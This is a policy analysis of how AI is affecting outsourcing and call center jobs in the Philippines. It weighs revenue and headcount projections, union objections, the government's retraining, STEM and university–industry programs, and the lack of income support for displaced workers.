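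In 2022 the IT and Business Process Association of the Philippines (IBPAP) aimed for 2.5 million workers by 2028. In July 2026 it cut that target to between 1.85 million and 2.14 million (Ammachchi, *The Philippine Paradox*, 2026). It added in September that the lower number is for a slow-growth scenario and the higher one for an accelerated scenario (Newsbytes.PH, *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push*, 2026). The last column below is revenue divided by the number of workers.

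| | Revenue (billion dollars) | Workers (million) | Revenue per worker (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 40.3 | 1.89 | 21,300 |
| 2028, slow growth | 43.3 | 1.85 | 23,400 |
| 2028, accelerated growth | 50.5 | 2.14 | 23,600 |
| 2028, target from 2022 | 59.0 | 2.50 | 23,600 |

Revenue per worker in 2028 is almost the same in all three projections, but the industry's total revenue differs. On these assumptions, revenue has to grow by about 10 percent over three years to keep employment from falling. In the slow scenario, revenue grows by only 7 percent.

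AI may still have contributed to the lower targets. If AI lets an agent handle more calls but the client demands a lower price for each, revenue per worker may hardly change even though the client needs fewer agents. The World Bank has warned that AI may reduce the value of some routine outsourcing work, according to the Asian Journal's *AI could lift productivity but pressure routine BPO work, World Bank says* (2026). The association's July briefing also covered geopolitical problems, so AI is not the only cause.

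Companies report modest effects on staffing. In the World Bank's case study, two thirds of Philippine firms that export digital services said they were implementing AI, but only a quarter had seen a shift in their mix of jobs. Ta-asan (2026) reports in *GenAI reshaping IT-BPM industry* that the Philippine central bank consulted the industry and concluded that generative AI would augment jobs more than displace them in the near term. Both findings rely on companies' own accounts, and companies have reasons to avoid talking about layoffs.

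### The workers' objections

The BPO Industry Employees Network (BIEN), which represents call center and digital workers, does not oppose AI itself. Its president, Mylene Cabalona, says workers welcome technology that makes their jobs easier, but she objects to companies using it to eliminate positions. She says that when software took over quality scoring, companies reassigned hundreds of employees, dismissed them or put them on floating status.

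Floating status lets an employer suspend someone's work for up to six months without formally ending the job. Ammachchi reports that, according to workers, the American outsourcing company TTEC did this to at least 1,500 people after the telephone company Verizon ended a contract. Ammachchi gives no evidence that AI caused Verizon to leave. Headcounts may understate the damage to workers, since those who are suspended still count as employees.

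BIEN also disputes Aldaba's expectation that the time AI saves will go to more creative work. Cabalona says managers raise performance targets instead. In one example from Davao Today, agents now have 170 seconds for tasks that used to allow 200. An agent can therefore complete nearly 18 percent more tasks an hour, and the whole benefit goes into handling more tasks. The job may also become harder, because agents have fewer easy calls in which to recover when a chatbot takes the simple ones.

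The network wants the government to regulate AI at work and companies to tell employees how it will affect their jobs. Like Aldaba, it also wants more retraining. Its evidence comes mainly from its members' experiences, which cannot show how common such cases are. In Hufana's *Reluctance to integrate AI leaves BPO workers even more vulnerable*, another labor group, the Alliance of Call Center Workers, said that AI was not yet disruptive and that it was more concerned about managers' reluctance to train their staff.

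### Whether higher-value work can absorb them

In 2018, Aldaba advised moving beyond voice calls, and AMRO and the World Bank now recommend much the same. The move is attractive because, by AMRO's figures, contact centers earned about $19,700 per worker in 2024, while the rest of the industry earned about $32,600.

The outsourcing industry has little capacity outside contact centers to absorb workers displaced by AI. Only about 200,000 people worked in the rest of the industry. If AI eliminated a tenth of contact center jobs, that part would have to grow by about 80 percent to employ everyone affected. Global capability centers, which multinational companies set up to do their own specialist work, have created just over 20,000 jobs in the Philippines so far.

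Some of the work on Aldaba's list is no longer safe to move into either. An industry speaker told CoinGeek that AI systems can now do tasks companies used to give to junior lawyers and software developers, and he compared the systems' case reviews to those of a junior associate. Cucio and Hennig count lawyers among the workers AI is likely to help, but outsourced legal work may consist largely of such reviews, without the responsibility and personal contact that protect a lawyer's job.

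## Retraining, STEM education and ties between universities and industry

Many call center workers displaced by AI would need training for work outside the industry. In Aldaba's plan, employers say which skills they need, schools teach them, trainees practice in companies, and the government pays part of the cost. If any of these steps fails, a worker can finish a course and still not find a job.

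### Naming the skills employers want

In 2021 the DTI launched the Philippine Skills Framework, a set of guides, one for each sector, that government and industry draw up together. Each guide lists the sector's jobs, the skills they require, the training people need and the usual routes to promotion. Employers can use a guide to write job advertisements, workers can use it to see what a better job requires, and colleges can use it to revise their courses.

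In *The Philippine Review of Economics*, Aldaba argues that hiring based on skills would also help people move quickly between occupations. For example, a laid-off call center agent with no qualification in logistics may already be good at tracing orders and dealing with angry customers.

Aldaba told a forum covered by the Manila Bulletin that, by September 2023, government and industry had completed guides for game development, animation, and supply chain and logistics. Manufacturing and IT-BPM were also priorities, but she did not list either as finished. Games and animation fit her plan to move outsourcing into higher-value work, but they seem less useful to an assembler or a clerk who needs a new job soon.

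The guides can also go out of date. Elizabeth King of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, said in September 2026 that the jobs most vulnerable to AI are "exactly the jobs we have been investing in", meaning clerical support. She was speaking at a Philippine Institute for Development Studies (PIDS) conference, according to Newsbytes.PH's *PH urged to rethink workforce strategy as AI threatens clerical jobs* (2026). Employers know their current jobs better than those they will have in five years, so a guide based on their answers could steer people into work that is about to shrink.

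### Changing what schools teach

In 2019, Aldaba called for more education in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and said it could become "STEAM", with the A standing for both agriculture and the arts, Parrocha reported. Her concern about STEM came partly from figures she presented in 2018.

| Graduates | 2015 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| STEM | 235,000 (37 percent) | 214,000 (30 percent) |
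| Business administration, education and teacher training | 296,000 (47 percent) | 341,000 (49 percent) |

The number of STEM graduates fell by 9 percent, and their share fell faster because the total number of graduates was growing. But two years is a short period from which to infer a trend, and the figures are almost a decade old.

Her slides also contain evidence that a shortage of STEM graduates was not the main problem. They show that the Philippines ranked 17th in the world for science and engineering graduates, but 109th for education spending and 95th for the pupil-teacher ratio in secondary schools. People who had reached college made up 36 percent of the unemployed, so more degrees alone would not have guaranteed higher employment.

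Aldaba's later proposals extended beyond STEM students. In the Manila Bulletin's *DTI to plug gaps in AI usage in PH* (2023), she described plans to make data science, data visualization and storytelling general courses at universities, with separate routes for people who had left school. In 2025 she proposed adding AI to the national school curriculum and to teacher training.

The education department already had an Education Center for AI Research. In June 2025 the center presented two of its seven main projects, according to PIDS (2025). One assesses the danger to schools from floods, landslides and extreme heat, and the other analyzes subsidies for private schooling. These projects may help officials run schools better, but they don't teach pupils about AI. In September 2026, UP CIDS's *Industrial Policy in the Information Economy* (2026), a University of the Philippines policy brief,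 still called for teacher development, AI literacy and closer links between industry and universities.

### Practice inside companies

Aldaba complained in 2023 that interns do too little inside companies to learn how those companies operate. She warned that graduates who cannot practice what they have learned get stuck in low-paid jobs they did not train for. She wanted better internships, apprenticeships, and time in industry for teachers.

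Companies offer poor internships because a good internship takes up a supervisor's time, and the intern may then go to work for a competitor. Many small firms also have no modern equipment to train interns on.

To help small firms, the DTI planned an Industry 4.0 pilot factory where workers could learn to use robots and connected machines and companies could build prototypes. The Philippine Economic Society reported that Aldaba announced it in November 2019, along with an academy for small and medium-sized firms. In June 2024, she was still describing the factory as a plan. Even if the DTI builds it, workers in distant provinces would have trouble reaching a single factory.

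Work placements for students have made more progress. The education department and a private-sector partner ran a small trial of an improved senior high school program, and 96 percent of participants completed it. They planned a full pilot for the 2025–26 school year, according to the Manila Bulletin's *AI training a bold step toward a future-ready workforce* (2025). The completion rate suggests that students found the placements manageable, but it does not show whether they learned more than the interns Aldaba described.

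Congress has also passed the Enterprise-Based Education and Training Framework Act, which promotes workplace training. In *MBC urges gov't to ensure Filipino workers with job security*, the Makati Business Club welcomes the law and asks for another on lifelong learning.

### Sharing the cost

In 2023 Aldaba said the DTI was exploring subsidies for course fees and internet packages, because cost and poor connections kept people from learning online. The government was also considering tax incentives for employers who train their staff, especially in cybersecurity and advanced IT.

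The CREATE Act already gives some companies extra tax deductions for training. Large companies pay income tax at 25 percent and smaller ones at 20 percent, so an extra 100 pesos of deductions saves a large company 25 pesos and a smaller one 20. A company saves nothing if it makes no profit or is on an income tax holiday, which the same law grants for four to seven years.

Tax incentives also work best for people whose employers want to keep them. A call center that expects to need fewer agents has little reason to train them for jobs elsewhere. Within a company, the focus on cybersecurity and advanced IT would probably favor staff who already have technical skills. At the 2018 policy conference, Mia Mikic and Weiran Shang of the United Nations' regional commission instead suggested tax incentives to encourage companies to invest in their lower-paid workers, according to PIDS's *Proceedings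 of the Fourth Annual Public Policy Conference 2018* (2019).

Subsidies paid to learners could reach people who have already lost their jobs, if they are large enough. The education department's AI center found that private senior high school students still had to pay an average of 20,000 pesos despite a government subsidy of 9,000. A small subsidy for online courses could likewise help mainly people who can afford the rest of the fee.

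### Why universities and companies keep apart

In her 2018 slides, Aldaba described "widespread mistrust" between universities and industry and said academics had too little incentive to do research that companies could use. *Industrial policy for innovation*, which she wrote with Fernando Aldaba of Ateneo de Manila University, explains the problem in more detail.

Universities judge researchers by their publications, so a professor who spends a year solving a factory's problem may gain nothing toward promotion. Taxes also take much of what a professor earns from a joint project, and independent consulting pays better. Many academics worry about who will own the results.

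Companies find universities complicated to deal with and know little about what university researchers do. Those willing to contribute to government-funded research have no legally approved way to pay. Others are reluctant because universities want full control over intellectual property.

Better links between universities and industry could help workers if they lead colleges to teach what employers use, or if joint research creates new products and jobs. But the Philippines had only 172 researchers per million people in 2018, compared with about 1,700 in Thailand.

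### Regional innovation centers and AI centers

Aldaba's main remedy is a network of Regional Inclusive Innovation Centers (RIICs), meant to connect universities, companies, investors and government offices. The DTI started pilots in Cebu, Davao, Legazpi and Cagayan de Oro in 2019, initially as a virtual platform. By June 2024 there were 13 centers.

Each pilot focused on industries that suited its region: electronics and semiconductors in Cebu, pili nuts in Legazpi, and coffee, cacao, fruits and nuts in Davao and Cagayan de Oro. The Davao center produced an app that helps small firms find government services. In Cebu, companies are working with universities on research and on training programs for workers. Aldaba and Aldaba don't report how many people have trained there or found jobs.

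The centers may help companies find researchers and learn to trust them, but universities and lawmakers would have to change how universities promote professors, how the government taxes project income and how companies may pay for public research. Funding was also uncertain, and in 2024 Aldaba wrote that the DTI's Industry 4.0 plans needed a more permanent budget.

She wanted the Center for AI Research to do similar work for AI alone. Government and business would run it together, and its data scientists would carry out research, advise companies and teach data literacy. The DTI opened the center in 2024, but the education and science departments now have AI centers of their own. The separate centers could repeat a problem Aldaba identified in 2018, that the agencies that fund research coordinated too little.

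The science department's AI program trained more than 400 researchers, officials and people from small firms in its first year, according to DOST-ASTI's *DOST Marks First Year of AI Flagship Program*. That may be a useful start for the institutions involved, but the number trained is tiny compared with the number of workers who might need a new occupation.

### What the programs had delivered by 2026

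Larger training programs have started since Aldaba left the DTI. Much of the work falls to the Technical Education and Skills Development Authority (TESDA), which oversees vocational training and aims to teach one million workers AI skills. The figures below come from the European Chamber of Commerce of the Philippines' *AI is reshaping work in the Philippines* (2026) and InsiderPH's *AI roadmap, jobs strategy pushed to future-proof Filipinos*.

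| Program | Reported figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| TESDA training in AI and data skills | 641 million pesos for 35,000 learners | Money and places |
| TESDA's online AI courses | About 90,000 by July 2026 | Enrollments |
| Digital training for civil servants | 50,000 by 2027 | Target |
| Job fairs in 2025 | Nearly 5,000 of more than 32,000 job seekers | People hired on the spot |

Only the job fair figures include the number of people hired, and the fairs match workers with vacancies instead of training them. About 15 percent of those who attended got a job that day. The other figures show that the government is spending money and that people want to learn, but people who enroll in a course may not finish it, and finishing it may not lead to a job.

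TESDA's 641 million pesos works out to about 18,300 pesos per learner. Training one million people at that rate would cost 18.3 billion pesos, so TESDA will probably have to rely heavily on cheaper online courses. Even if no one was counted twice, the people in its two programs would make up only an eighth of the target.

TESDA could test whether its training works by comparing graduates' jobs and pay a year later with those of similar people who had not taken a course. Alexis Antoniades, an economist who formerly taught at Georgetown University in Qatar, has called for data on where people work and which tasks they do, not just whether they have a job. He was speaking at a meeting covered by Newsbytes.PH in *PH needs better data to track workers behind AI boom, says economist* (2026). Data on tasks could show whether a clerk who kept the same job after training was doing different work.

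### Reaching small firms and clerical workers

Retraining may miss the people who need it most. The National AI Upskilling Roadmap, a joint government and business plan, includes digital literacy for the general public. But Sherwin Pelayo, whose association of AI and analytics professionals is a partner in the plan, says it aims to turn the Philippines from an AI user into an AI builder. That goal, like the DTI's 2024 roadmap, suits specialists better than displaced clerks.

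Aldaba wanted the pilot factory to train workers at small firms. Internet subsidies could help people who live far from a training center. In 2025 she also asked for more training money to go through local governments.

Sending training money through local governments could leave the least training in the places that already have the fewest alternatives. Most local governments have low or moderate readiness to adopt AI themselves, according to a study that Francis Mark Quimba presented at a PIDS webinar in April 2026. "The intent is there, but the implementation and budget allocation are not," Quimba said. Many local governments lack technical staff and equipment, and Metro Manila is far ahead of several other regions.

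Motivated workers can also struggle to find a suitable course. In PIDS's *Skills mismatch hampers Philippine economic growth, experts say*, Josuah Reyes, a 30-year-old mechanic who wanted a more technical job, said that the training available did not match what employers were looking for. The Skills Framework is meant to solve this problem, but it can only do so if colleges change their courses.

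### Fewer first jobs for trainees

Training normally prepares someone for a junior job, where they gain the experience needed for a better one. At the April webinar, Antoniades warned that AI was disrupting this path. He asked how companies would get senior lawyers or experienced finance professionals if they stopped hiring beginners.

Aldaba's proposals for internships and apprenticeships are a partial answer, because they let people gain experience before a company hires them permanently. But companies have to agree to take trainees, and they have traditionally done so partly because beginners did simple, useful work while they learned. If AI does that work, each trainee costs more and contributes less. Paying companies to take apprentices might then help more than paying for another online course.

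### Whether the new skills will last

AI may also take over some of the data and coding work that Aldaba wants people to learn. Antoniades analyzed more than 1.5 billion job vacancies in the United States and China and found that different occupations increasingly required the same digital skills, such as programming, data analysis and data visualization. This supports Aldaba's idea of teaching data skills to all students. But vacancies show what employers want now, and demand may change before a student who starts a four-year degree in 2026 graduates in 2030.

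Antoniades expects communication, critical thinking and creativity to become more valuable as technical work gets easier. The World Bank's *Harnessing AI for Better Jobs in East Asia and Pacific* (2026) describes rising demand for AI expertise together with analytical and social skills. Aldaba's program could accommodate both technical and non-technical skills, since she wants schools to teach AI ethics as well as technical subjects.

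Learning to judge AI's output may be safer than learning one programming language. In a labor department study, some employees said AI had increased their workload because they had to check its answers for errors. Someone who has processed invoices for ten years knows what a wrong one looks like, so a short course could build on that knowledge. But a company needs fewer people to check invoices than to process them by hand.

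### Income during retraining

In her chapter for the 2018 conference, Aldaba called for "safety nets through innovation and R&D along with education and training". These safety nets would mainly help people find new work, whereas the term usually refers to income or insurance for people who lose their jobs.

Yasuyuki Sawada of the Asian Development Bank agreed at the same conference that outsourcing workers would need retraining. He cited an estimate that in 2016, 47 percent of them did process-driven work requiring little abstract thinking, and he gave medical transcriptionists as an example of workers whom software might replace. He also called for unemployment benefits, wider health insurance, public works programs and income transfers, with a broader tax base to help pay for them. Speaking about clean energy jobs in 2026, Khalid Hassan, the International Labour Organization's country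 director, said the government should support workers through periods of transition as well as improve training, according to People Matters.

Suppose a call center agent earning 15,000 pesos a month loses her job and takes a three-month full-time course. At TESDA's average cost, the government might spend 18,300 pesos on her training, but she would go without 45,000 pesos in wages. Subsidies for fees and internet access would not replace that income. Without savings, she would probably have to take whatever work she could find, even if the course would have led to a better job.
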